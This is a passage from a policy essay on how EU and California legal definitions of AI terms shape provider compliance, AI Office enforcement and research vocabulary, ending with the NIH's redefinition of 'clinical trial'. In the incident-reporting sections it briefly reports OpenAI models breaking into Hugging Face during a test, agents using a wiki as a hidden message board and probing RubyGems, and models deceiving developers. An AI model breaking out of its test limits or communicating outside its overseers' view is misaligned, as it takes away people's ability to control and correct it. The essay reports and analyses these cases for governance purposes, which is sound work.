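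A law can change expectations quickly. A company that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP knows that the Commission expects it to check whether the model carries systemic risk, and it can assume that its competitors are doing the same. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, writes that the AI Office's first information requests showed that it expected providers to have already checked the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. But a norm that depends on sanctions may not hold where they don't apply. An engineer could follow the Act's definition in a notification and ignore it in conversation with colleagues.

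The philosopher Céline Henne counts enforcement as part of implementing a new concept. People backed by an institutional or intellectual authority enforce the concept through "deontic scorekeeping", which means keeping track of what others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to claim. Regulators do this almost literally. A provider that notifies the Commission of a model accepts certain duties, and officials can later compare its conduct with what it wrote.

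Queloz and Bieber agree that institutions can overcome the implementation problem, but they ask whether we should want them to. Whoever controls the concepts people use has some control over what they can easily think or object to, and democratic consent means little without freedom of thought.

By that test, a definition in a statute is fairly easy to justify. Elected legislators adopted it and can repeal it, and the scope clause leaves critics free to call a model whatever they like outside legal proceedings. Definitions become harder to justify as legislators delegate more of the work. The Commission raised its indicative threshold for general-purpose models tenfold without a vote in Parliament, and a standards committee supplied much of the meaning of "harm". The Commission published a draft of its guidelines first, and the Court of Justice can reject its reading of the Act. But many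 people affected by a standard may not know that anyone is drafting it, which makes it harder to object.

### What would count as success?

A legal definition can succeed in some respects and fail in others, so it helps to separate four outcomes:

- **Classification:** the companies and people the law binds use the definition to decide whether it covers them.
- **Reasoning and reporting:** they also use it when they assess risks and describe what happened.
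- **Official application:** officials apply the definition in the same way to similar cases.
- **Outside adoption:** people whom the law does not bind start using the word in the legal sense.

A company might classify its models perfectly because a spreadsheet flags any training run above 10^25 FLOP, while its safety team assesses dangers in terms the Act doesn't use. Officials might apply a definition consistently but in a way few companies expected. Only outside adoption would begin to change a word's standing meaning. The other three are enough for a law to work, and the EU now has a short enforcement record to check them against.

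### The powers since August 2026

Duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year, according to the European Commission, the AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. It still prefers such talks, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to use stronger powers when they are not sufficient. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the articles that provide them:

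- Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or have experts do so, and demand access for that purpose.
- Article 93 lets it order a provider to comply with its duties, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines.

According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving it false or incomplete information, or for refusing access to a model. Before issuing an order under Article 93, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the provider, which can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding.

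A separate regulation on procedure entered into force on 10 August. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the regulation's rules on choosing independent experts, giving them technical access to models, and letting providers see the file and respond to preliminary findings. The Commission has also opened channels for others to report suspected violations, which give outsiders a way to challenge a provider's account of its own conduct. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model.

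The threat of a recall may be weaker than it sounds. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, who points out that a provider can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut the model down and is using another. The Commission's rule that later versions normally count as the same model may help, but a provider could still train a new model from scratch.

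### The first information requests

According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in an interview two days later that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Some later reports, including The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), give the date as 1 September, but that was the day the Commission announced the requests.

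Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The questions varied by company. Euractiv says that the AI Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright, and some developers of the most advanced models about security. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in close contact with others. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their additional duties under Article 55.

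The security questions covered how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. In October, Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that the questions also covered whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. Constantin reported the same month that the AI Office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it judged the documents they had supplied voluntarily to be insufficient.

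These extra questions are evidence that legal classification has practical effects. The AI Office needed some idea of which companies provided models with systemic risk before it could direct its questions about Article 55 to them. A company with no model in that legal category did not have to answer the questions, even if researchers would have considered its model dangerous.

### How providers classify and report

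Some signs suggest that providers classify their models by the Act's definitions. The European Commission says that most relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice and are implementing it, and that it has received information since the notification duty began. However, it doesn't give the number of notifications, and that number would exclude any model a provider wrongly left out. Classification is also where a legal definition can most easily succeed, because providers usually only have to estimate training compute and compare it with 10^25.

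Providers comply less fully with the duties that follow. The Act requires them to publish a summary of their training data, but Euractiv reported that many had supplied only sketchy information or none by the time of the first requests. These providers may still be using the legal definition, since a company can know that it provides a general-purpose model and fail to publish the summary.

Incident reports are more informative because a provider has to judge whether an event meets the definition of a "serious incident". The Act requires providers to report such incidents "without undue delay". Three incidents involving OpenAI's models became public between July and September 2026.

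| Incident | Did OpenAI file a formal report with the AI Office? |
|---|---|
| Models break into Hugging Face during a security test | Yes |
| Agents use a German-language wiki as a message board | Press reports conflict |
| Agents target RubyGems, a registry of software | No, according to the Commission |

Cornelißen writes on the wiki that the Commission confirmed to Reuters on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says the company did not report the incident. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when any report had arrived, and warned companies that incident reports are "not just a tick-box".

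Independent security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems in May, and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" relatively narrowly, since it did report the Hugging Face attack, which appears to be the worst of the three.

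If that is right, the definition is working as a shared standard even though OpenAI may have applied it wrongly. A company that doesn't report an incident because it decides the incident caused none of the four results in Article 3 is using the Act's definition. But OpenAI might instead have failed to consider the question, or considered the incident reportable and chosen not to report it. Any of these would explain the missing report, so it doesn't establish whether OpenAI's staff used the definition.

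On 16 September, OpenAI publicly disclosed further cases of what it called "misalignment" and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster. This category concerns how a model behaves, while the Act defines a serious incident by its results. If a model deceives its developer but causes no damage, that could easily count as misalignment but not as a serious incident. So even a company that follows the Act carefully may find the legal definition of limited use for deciding what its engineers should investigate.

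Companies still have a lot of discretion over incident reporting. Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) at the end of November that companies decide how, when and what to report after AI systems break out of their intended limits. The Act can penalise a company for reporting too little, but officials first have to learn about the incident, and in the RubyGems case outside researchers made it public.

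### How consistently officials apply the definitions

The Commission alone enforces the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. This avoids a situation in which authorities in the 27 member states could reach different conclusions about the same model. But the Commission has described the Act's reach in ways that are hard to reconcile.

In September the Commission told Soares that providers' duties apply to a model's whole life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The official quoted by Euronews ruled out enforcing the Act during testing unless a model gets out. Both statements can be true, because a duty can exist even when nobody enforces it, but a provider reading both would have trouble deciding what to do about an incident that stayed inside a test environment. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that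 experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release.

The European Commission also calls its regulatory considerations on AI agents preliminary and says it is still monitoring developments, so officials may later change how they apply the systemic-risk criteria to similar models.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the Commission treats similar companies alike. It did not name the recipients of its first information requests, and it gave no details of its discussions with OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Some of this secrecy protects security measures and trade secrets. Still, if two companies have similar incidents and only one receives an information request, outsiders can't tell whether the Commission interpreted the definition differently for each or knew more about one of them.

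Staffing may also affect how evenly the AI Office can work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported before enforcement began that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The 60 independent experts on the Act's scientific panel can help the office, including by advising on classification. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

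Most measures reported so far are requests and talks, so they provide little evidence of how officials would defend a disputed classification. The Commission would have to give reasons for a fine or a recall, and a provider could then challenge those reasons before the Court of Justice.

### A second word with the same spelling?

Someone persuaded by Deutsch could accept all this evidence and still deny that any meaning has changed. On this view, California created a second term with the same spelling as "frontier model", just as "bank" can mean the side of a river or a place to keep money. The legislature stipulated a meaning, as anyone can, and researchers can still say in correct English that a weak model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is far from the frontier.

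The objection is right about English, but it underestimates what the legislature has achieved. Someone who announces that "dog" means cats needs other people to agree to use the word that way, but companies can't decline to apply SB 53's definition in the same way. When a compliance officer asks whether the company has trained a frontier model, the statutory sense determines the answer that matters, because the company has duties if the answer is yes, and a large developer that neglects them risks a penalty. In compliance work, the statutory sense has the kind of shared use that Koch describes, and getting many organisations to share it is not trivial.

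Legal penalties give people a reason to apply a category, but not much reason to think that the law's term is its proper name. If California had written "category 1 model" instead of "frontier model", the same companies would have had the same duties. A company could carry out most safety measures without its staff ever using the statutory phrase. The exception is a duty to write something, such as a notification or an incident report, where using the legal term correctly is part of complying.

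The comparison with "bank" also understates how closely the legal and ordinary senses are related. The financial sense of "bank" isn't revised to match the river sense. But SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to recommend changes that keep "frontier model" in line with models at the frontier of AI development, and the Supreme Court used the ordinary sense of "chemical weapon" to interpret a statutory one. The legal and ordinary senses are therefore related senses of one term, though the law controls only the legal sense.

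People can confuse related senses more easily than unrelated ones. If a company says its model caused no "serious incident", a lawyer at the AI Office would think of the definition in Article 3, but a member of the public might conclude that nothing serious had happened.

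## Have legal definitions changed how AI researchers write?

Legal definitions have changed how some AI researchers write, mainly those who write for regulators or about regulation. Others keep their own definitions of the same terms, sometimes noting that the legal definitions differ. No law requires researchers to use the AI Act's definition of "systemic risk" in their papers, so those who use it have either chosen it or accepted a commission that called for it.

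### Taking the definition as it stands

In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) quote the AI Act's definition of systemic risk and use it throughout. They acknowledge that the term means something else in finance. They follow the Act because it is the world's first comprehensive AI regulation and they expect its definitions to set precedents elsewhere.

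Three researchers built the taxonomy by screening 1,781 academic documents and keeping 86, in which they found 13 categories of risk and 50 contributing factors. Their search terms included "catastrophic risk", "existential harm" and "societal impact" as well as "systemic risk". The taxonomy therefore applies a legal term to research that may have used different words, and using the 86 documents to measure how many academics write about "systemic risk" would overstate the number.

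Uuk and colleagues also summarise the definition more loosely than the Act states it. Their abstract describes systemic risks as large-scale threats that can affect entire societies or economies. This omits the condition that narrows the legal term most, which is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Their categories include discrimination and environmental harm, although models far less capable than the best can contribute to both. Researchers also seem able to use the Act's terms without thinking them well drafted. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a co-author, later wrote with Hacker and Edwards that the Act should define systemic risk separately from the test for extra duties.

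*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) gave its expert participants the Act's definition of systemic risk and four categories of risk taken from the Act, including harmful bias. Their answers are about systemic risk as the study presented it, which may differ from what they mean by the phrase in their own work.

Some researchers used the Act's terms because the EU asked them to. From September 2024 to June 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a pool of outside experts to develop ways of applying the Act's categories, which led to six reports (European Commission, 2025). *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) addresses "high-impact capabilities", one of the Act's vaguest terms. Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which is better known for testing whether models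 deceive the people who oversee them.

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, tried to make "significant generality" measurable. They started from 14 cognitive abilities, drawn from theories of human and artificial intelligence, and reduced them to four domains:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
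- quantitative and logical reasoning

Evaluators would test a model in each domain with existing benchmarks, taking into account how demanding each question is and how well humans do. They would then combine the four results into one score and compare it with a threshold, which Burden and colleagues left for others to set.

The way evaluators combine the scores can change whether a model counts as general-purpose. Suppose a model scores 4 in three domains and 1 in the fourth, and the threshold is 3. The ordinary average is 3.25, so the model counts as general-purpose. The geometric mean, which is more sensitive to low scores, is about 2.8, and the harmonic mean, which is more sensitive still, is about 2.3, so the model doesn't qualify under either. The Act's wording doesn't support any one of the three over the others.

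*A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* brought this work to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Machine-learning researchers are clearly willing to work on a legal definition, but it is unclear whether they would use "general-purpose AI model" in the Act's sense in papers on other topics.

### Changing a clause and translating the rest

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, follow the Act's terms with one exception. Their profile, from the University of California, Berkeley, is voluntary guidance for developers of the most advanced models. They describe their use of "general purpose AI model" as very similar to the Act's, but they include models used for research because anyone with access to a model can misuse it, even if the developer never releases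 it. Leaving out prototypes makes sense for the Act, which regulates products on a market, but not for a laboratory managing its own risks.

The first version of the profile, from 2023, mostly used the term "general purpose AI systems". The January 2025 version replaced it in most places with "GPAI/foundation models". Barrett and colleagues say they wanted to reflect their focus on the developers of underlying models, as opposed to companies that build applications on them. They add in a footnote that a single large model now usually forms the core of a system, and that they may return to the old term if developers start building powerful systems from many small models. The EU adopted the AI Act between the two versions, but they don't give it as a reason for the change.

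The law may still have had some influence. The same footnote refers to trends in governance as well as in development, and Barrett and colleagues want their terms to be broadly compatible with the Act's. But they don't cite any legal duty to change their wording.

Barrett and colleagues treat "frontier model" differently, by matching it to legal categories. Their profile defines a frontier model as a cutting-edge or highly capable general-purpose model. They say this roughly corresponds to the Act's models with systemic risk and to the "dual-use foundation models" of Executive Order 14110.

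The translation is very approximate. One of their examples of a model at or near the frontier in August 2024 is the largest version of Llama 3.1. Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute puts it above the threshold at which EU law presumes systemic risk. It was also large enough for the American category, but that category also required dangerous abilities, and neither the model's size nor its place near the frontier shows that it had them.

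The translation also soon went out of date. President Trump revoked the order in the same month the profile came out, as a footnote mentions. By the end of that year, California had its own legal definition of "frontier model", with a threshold that Llama 3.1 falls below.

RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* explains to American policymakers that most foundation models count as general-purpose AI under the Act. Readers can keep using the term "foundation model" and still find the right part of the law, as long as they remember that not every foundation model counts.

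Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) use both a research definition and a legal one in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They describe frontier AI as models at or near the state of the art, but to select jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, they applied the threshold of 10^26 operations from California's SB 53. France and Canada qualified because the estimated compute of models from Mistral AI and Cohere was below it. Other researchers can check a selection based on this number, whereas they could disagree about whether Mistral is "near" the state of the art. But the threshold is fixed, so it will become less useful for identifying frontier developers as training runs grow.

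### Keeping the research sense

More than 100 independent experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advice from a panel that included an EU nominee. They use "systemic risks" for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy, and they warn in a footnote that the AI Act uses the term differently. A comparison with the EU's Code of Practice shows that the difference is large.

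| Danger | Code of Practice | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Specified systemic risk | Malicious use |
| Cyberattacks | Specified systemic risk | Malicious use |
| Manipulation | Specified systemic risk | Malicious use |
| Loss of control | Specified systemic risk | Malfunction |
| Disruption of labour markets | Not specified | Systemic risk |
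| Threats to human autonomy | Not specified | Systemic risk |

None of the Code's four specified systemic risks is classed as systemic in the Safety Report. The report sorts risks by whether the harm comes from misuse of a model, a malfunction, or the effects of widespread use on society. The Act defines systemic risk by the scale of the harm and the capabilities behind it. Both approaches are reasonable, but a sentence about "systemic risks" would usually refer to different risks if it were moved from one document to the other.

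The Safety Report also uses "general-purpose AI" in its own sense. It includes models that predict the structure of several kinds of biological molecule, such as AlphaFold 3, because people can adapt them to many tasks. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), explicitly included AI that performs a wide range of sufficiently distinct tasks within one field, such as structural biology. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* points out that the AI Act leaves open whether a range of tasks within one field is enough. Burden and colleagues' cognitive tests would probably exclude most protein models.

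Alignment researchers have less legal vocabulary to adopt, because neither the Act nor the Code defines "alignment" or "misalignment". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* relies on researchers' own meanings, but papers like it can't show whether the field would resist a statutory definition, because there hasn't been one.

"Loss of control" is a better test, because the Code describes it. The Safety Report, published seven months after the Code, reserves the phrase for cases with no clear path to regaining control, a condition the Code leaves out. The experts who wrote it may have kept a wording they were used to. Schwab and colleagues cite the Safety Report for their description, but theirs covers systems that people cannot reliably control, correct, interrupt or shut down, with no condition about regaining control. That is closer to the Code, which they don't credit for it.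 Researchers don't seem to share one sense of the phrase, even when they cite each other.

Companies' safety frameworks are hard to interpret as evidence. The Safety Report counts 12 companies that published or updated "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" in 2025, when they were still largely voluntary. California has required large frontier developers to publish one since January 2026, so legal wording in the newer frameworks may show only that a company is complying with the law. METR's sample policy likewise follows a draft of the Code. But OpenAI chose "misalignment", a researchers' word, for the cases it disclosed in September 2026.

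### Research terms that became legal terms

Much of the influence has run from research to law. Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in a 2021 paper. In *Lineage Entries*, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues trace California's definition to that paper. Similar wording appears in the other main laws.

| Text | Training | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford paper, 2021 | Broad data, generally with self-supervision at scale | Adaptable to a wide range of downstream tasks |
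| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Broad data, generally with self-supervision | Applicable across a wide range of contexts |
| AI Act, 2024 | May include a large amount of data and self-supervision at scale | Competent at a wide range of distinct tasks |
| SB 53, 2025 | A broad data set | Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks |

Miranda Bogen, who wrote the entry on SB 53, explains that California removed the technical details from Stanford's definition and added the condition that developers design the model for generality of output. Bogen thinks the EU's deliberations probably influenced this. The slightly odd phrase "distinctive tasks" supports that view, because it appears in two recitals of the AI Act but not in the Stanford definition.

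Researchers also used "frontier model" before any of these laws defined it. Barrett and colleagues use the term for models that combine high capability with possible danger to the public, and they cite publications from 2022 and 2023 for that meaning. California law uses the same term but replaces both conditions with a numerical threshold.

The EU had no settled meaning of "general-purpose AI" to borrow. Schwab and colleagues cite two reviews by The Future Society, a policy organisation. The first found no common definition of general-purpose AI systems in the scientific literature in 2022, and the second, a year later, found no convergence among 28 academic and policy definitions. Researchers therefore had little to give up in adopting the Act's definition. This case resembles Deutsch's exception for new technical terms.

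A researcher can also take a term from the law and its meaning from somewhere else. Barrett and colleagues define "foundation model or general-purpose AI model" with the Stanford sentence, word for word. Someone who found their profile by searching for "general-purpose AI model" might conclude that the AI Act had changed their usage, but most of the definition is older than the Act.

### The OECD's part in the definitions

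Some legal and research definitions are alike because both descend from the same earlier text. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) traced where definitions of "AI model" and "AI system" came from. They searched three academic databases for papers published since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of either term or a synonym. Of the 896 records left after they removed duplicates and papers about particular applications, 37 met their criteria. They also searched more than 80 regulatory, standards, technical and policy documents by hand. In total, they found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms and 43 of AI models, counting some twice.

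Most of the definitions in regulations and standards go back to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In 2019 it adapted the account of an intelligent agent in Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. ISO, NIST and the drafters of the EU's AI Act then drew on the OECD. The OECD later revised its definition of an AI system, partly to fit EU law, and the Act's final text moved towards the revised wording. A researcher who cites the OECD may therefore use nearly the same wording as one who cites the Act.

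Sun and colleagues find that these revisions made the distinction between a model and a system less clear. In the textbook, a model is an agent's knowledge of how the world works. A robot might use one to predict that food will spoil in a closed fridge, while another part of the robot decides what to do about it. Today's language models do much of the deciding themselves, and it is hard to say what they are models of. The name "model" is partly left over from language modelling, the research field that produced their architecture.

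The OECD changed its definition of an AI model accordingly, from a representation of a system's surroundings in 2022 to a core component that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs in 2024. The 2024 document also describes a model as a representation and as an input-output function. If a model can be whatever turns inputs into outputs, it is unclear what the rest of the system does.

The AI Act gives providers of models and providers of systems different duties, so the line between a model and a system affects who has to do what. It can also affect whether a remedy works. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train the model behind it. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but these changed the system, and the data may have remained embedded in the model. Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as its trained parameters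 and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

They argue that the meanings of "AI model" and "AI system" changed more because the technology changed than because anyone set out to refine them. The history of "AI model" fits this argument well. A 2016 definition describes statistical approximations that work only part of the time, "foundation model" arrived in 2021 as models became more versatile, and the AI Act's definition followed. Barrett and colleagues' stated reasons for changing their terms also fit.

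The argument is weaker for "AI system", because Sun and colleagues themselves report that the OECD deliberately refined that definition with EU legislation in mind. Technology and law also changed during the same few years, so the order in which the definitions appeared can't fully separate their effects. The review covers only 37 academic studies, all chosen because they discuss definitions, so it can't show how researchers use the words in ordinary technical papers.

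### Did other countries follow the EU's terms?

Uuk and colleagues adopted the Act's definition partly because they expected it to set a global precedent. A study by Schwab and colleagues offers an early check on that expectation, at least for the term "general-purpose AI". It covers legislation, guidance and strategies in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, up to 30 July 2026.

Seventeen of the twenty have at least one definition of general-purpose AI or something close to it. But of the 52 definitions Schwab and colleagues found, only eight define "general-purpose AI". "Generative AI" appears in 27, "large language model" in 13 and "foundation model" in six. Just over two-thirds of the definitions don't mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, the central idea of the EU's term. Many simply list what a model produces, such as text or images.

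Definitions would have the most force in binding instruments, but only five of the 20 in the sample define the class of AI they regulate, compared with nearly half of the guidance and strategy documents. Outside the EU, only South Korea combines a description with a compute threshold and a power to designate models. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test.

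So far, the EU's term has not become the usual one abroad. The study excludes the United States and China, its sample of jurisdictions is deliberate rather than random, and two years is a short time for a precedent to spread. Still, a researcher with readers in several countries can't assume they will all take "general-purpose AI model" to mean the EU's category.

Schwab and colleagues credit the AI Act with the regulatory concept of general-purpose AI, but they don't use its definitions unchanged either. They wrote their own six-dimension definition of general-purpose AI to compare different laws. For systemic risk, they set a threshold based on a financial definition and the OECD's idea of a serious AI hazard. If they had used the Act's definition, they would have found few systemic-risk rules outside the EU, only because other legislatures hadn't copied its wording.

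### Adoption, shared sources and audience

The Act clearly caused the wording of the Joint Research Centre's reports, which were written to apply it. Its influence is less clear for Uuk and colleagues, who chose the legal sense freely but hoped to inform regulators about to use it. Barrett and colleagues also had a policy audience, and they used a Stanford definition that American legislators drew on too. The strongest evidence of a change in researchers' usage would be technical research on an unrelated subject in which researchers adopted a legal sense for its own merits, but none of these works is of that kind.

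Neither Sun and colleagues nor Schwab and colleagues count how often researchers use a term in its legal sense each year, so their figures can't show whether the practice is growing. A simple word count wouldn't show this either, because it would include papers that quote legal definitions only because they are about regulation. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), for instance, quotes the definitions of general-purpose models in an appendix because it is about the Act. A useful count would sample technical papers from before and after 2024, exclude those about regulation, and have readers classify the sense of each use without knowing the paper's date.

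### How to write about "systemic risk"

Researchers who use a term in its legal sense can make more definite claims, and their findings are more likely to be useful to regulators, who can connect them to a legal duty. Readers can also more easily check whether a model used 10^26 operations than whether it is "highly capable".

Legal definitions are easy to misstate. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024) lists self-supervised training as a condition for a general-purpose model, but the EU AI Act's definition mentions it only as one case it covers. Someone relying on the paper would wrongly exclude a versatile model trained in another way. The paper also treats training above 10^25 operations as enough to give a model systemic risk, but under the Act, passing that threshold only creates a presumption.

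A term's legal meaning can also change after a paper is published. New York narrowed its definition of "frontier model" within months of enacting it. Under the AI Act, "high-impact capabilities" depend on the best models at the time, so a danger correctly called a systemic risk in 2026 could no longer be one in 2028, even if nothing new had been learned about it. Researchers who use a legal definition should therefore cite the article and date of the legal text. Those who work for AI companies should also be careful because a regulator might read "serious incident" in a company's paper as an admission that the company had a duty to report one.

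Often the safest course is to describe the risk and leave the label out. Consider the sentence "Frontier AI poses systemic risks that current tests do not measure." It could mean at least three things:

- **The AI Act's sense:** "The most capable general-purpose models may make large-scale cyberattacks much easier than older models do, which would be a systemic risk under Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act (text of July 2026). Current tests do not measure this."
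- **The Safety Report's sense:** "If many employers adopt general-purpose AI at once, large numbers of people may lose their jobs. Tests of individual models do not measure this."
- **The financial sense:** "If many banks rely on the same AI model, a single fault could interrupt lending across the financial system. Tests at any one bank would not measure this."

Only the first version needs the legal term, and only because it makes a claim about the law. Each version also requires different evidence. A researcher would have to compare new models with old ones to support the first, study employment to support the second, and find out which banks use which models to support the third.

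## What happened in other sciences when rules redefined a research term?

Researchers in medicine and materials science have worked under official definitions for much longer than AI researchers have. US health officials redefined "clinical trial" in 2014 and partly reversed the change in 2026. Federal categories of race and ethnicity have shaped American medical data since 1977, and the EU has had a definition of "nanomaterial" since 2011.

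### "Clinical trial" at the NIH

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, had a practical reason to define "clinical trial". The Transmitter's *NIH scraps policy that classified basic research in people as clinical trials* traces the new definition to a 2012 study in The BMJ. That study looked at research listed on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, and found that only 22% of the studies due to end in 2009 had reported their results by January 2011. Members of Congress asked whether the NIH's own data showed the same. According to two former officials, the agency couldn't answer, partly because it had no definition clear enough to produce a list of its trials.

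NIH (2014) defined a clinical trial as a research study that assigns one or more people to one or more interventions, under a plan made in advance, to evaluate the effects on "health-related biomedical or behavioral outcomes". It defined an intervention as a manipulation of a person or their environment to modify a health-related process or endpoint. Its examples of outcomes ranged from lung capacity to reading comprehension. The NIH said it did not intend to expand the category.

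The definition applied to research that the NIH funded or carried out, including grant applications due from January 2015. It became more burdensome in 2016, when the NIH announced that researchers running trials would have to apply through special funding calls, train their staff in good clinical practice, and register their studies and report results on ClinicalTrials.gov.

Many psychologists and neuroscientists do experiments that could fit this definition even though the participants are healthy and no treatment is involved. *Unintended consequences*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, gives the example of a study in which healthy students hear one sound before trying to recognise another. The first sound could count as an intervention, and speech perception as a health-related outcome. The post criticises the NIH's own examples as inconsistent, since they apparently treated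 vision and memory in adults as health-related but not learning in children.

Basic researchers were slow to object. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Congress Stops NIH From Implementing New Clinical Trials Policy*, they were unaware of the policy until June 2017 because they would not have been watching for something labelled "clinical trials". Under the ordinary meaning of the term, the rule did not concern them. Drafters who advise against defining "cattle" to include pigs worry about readers like these, who rely on a word's ordinary meaning.

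More than 3,500 researchers signed an open letter once they noticed the new definition. They supported making research more transparent but objected to the "clinical trial" label and its consequences. For instance, training grants could not pay for clinical trials, so they could no longer pay for basic research with human participants. Patients searching the registry would also find experiments that had nothing to do with treatment.

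### The reading changed more than the definition

In November 2018, more than 20 scientific and university organisations sent the NIH a joint letter, posted online by the eye research association ARVO (2018), arguing that basic studies did not fit the agency's 2014 definition of a clinical trial. They said the NIH had widened the definition's scope in 2017 by revising the case studies that show how to apply it, and that the earlier case studies had left basic research out. FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, signed the letter, but its *NIH’s Expanding Definition of a Clinical Trial* (2023) also blames the 2014 definition and the original case studies.

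The societies had good reason to say in their letter that classifying basic research as clinical trials would mislead people, because the NIH was also publishing these studies in a registry where the public expects to find trials in the usual sense. But it is strange that they called the classification "factually invalid", since a stipulative definition can't be false.

In March 2018, in a statement accompanying that year's budget, Congress directed the NIH to delay enforcing its policy for fundamental research and to consult the researchers affected. Studies that had counted as trials under the older policy still had to comply.

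The resulting compromise relaxed some of the duties but kept the classification. NIH's *Delayed Enforcement and Short-Term Flexibilities for Some Requirements* (2018) let basic researchers report results on other platforms and delayed enforcement of registration and reporting. NIH still required the clinical trial form and expected staff to take the training. The notice describes these studies as both basic science and clinical trials under the NIH definition, a premise the societies rejected in their letter a few months later.

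The registry was a poor fit for this research. Reporting one trial takes an average of 40 hours, according to a federal estimate quoted in the joint letter. A laboratory that runs ten experiments with ten people each would have to file ten reports, while a single trial with 100 people would need only one. The Association for Psychological Science's *Register and Report* describes a review of 12 cases by the National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry. One case was a brain-imaging project that had lasted 26 years and included 66 sub-experiments with 190 outcome measures. It is hard to say when such a project should register or when its results are due.

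The NIH extended the delay several times, and in 2025 extended it indefinitely (*Flexibilities for Registration and Results Reporting of Prospective Basic Experimental Studies*, 2025). The following year, NIH's *Basic Experimental Studies in Humans (BESH)* (2026) announced that basic experiments would no longer be classified as clinical trials in applications due from 25 May 2026. It also acknowledged that the NIH had expanded the categories of research it considered trials, contrary to the 2014 notice.

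The NIH did this without rewriting the main sentence of the definition. It now considers an outcome health-related only if the outcome has the potential to advance health directly. The application form asks four questions based on the definition. According to NIH's *Implementation of Changes for Basic Experimental Studies with Humans* (2026), the answer to all four used to be yes for a typical basic experiment. The answer to the last question, whether the effect is a health-related outcome, is now no.

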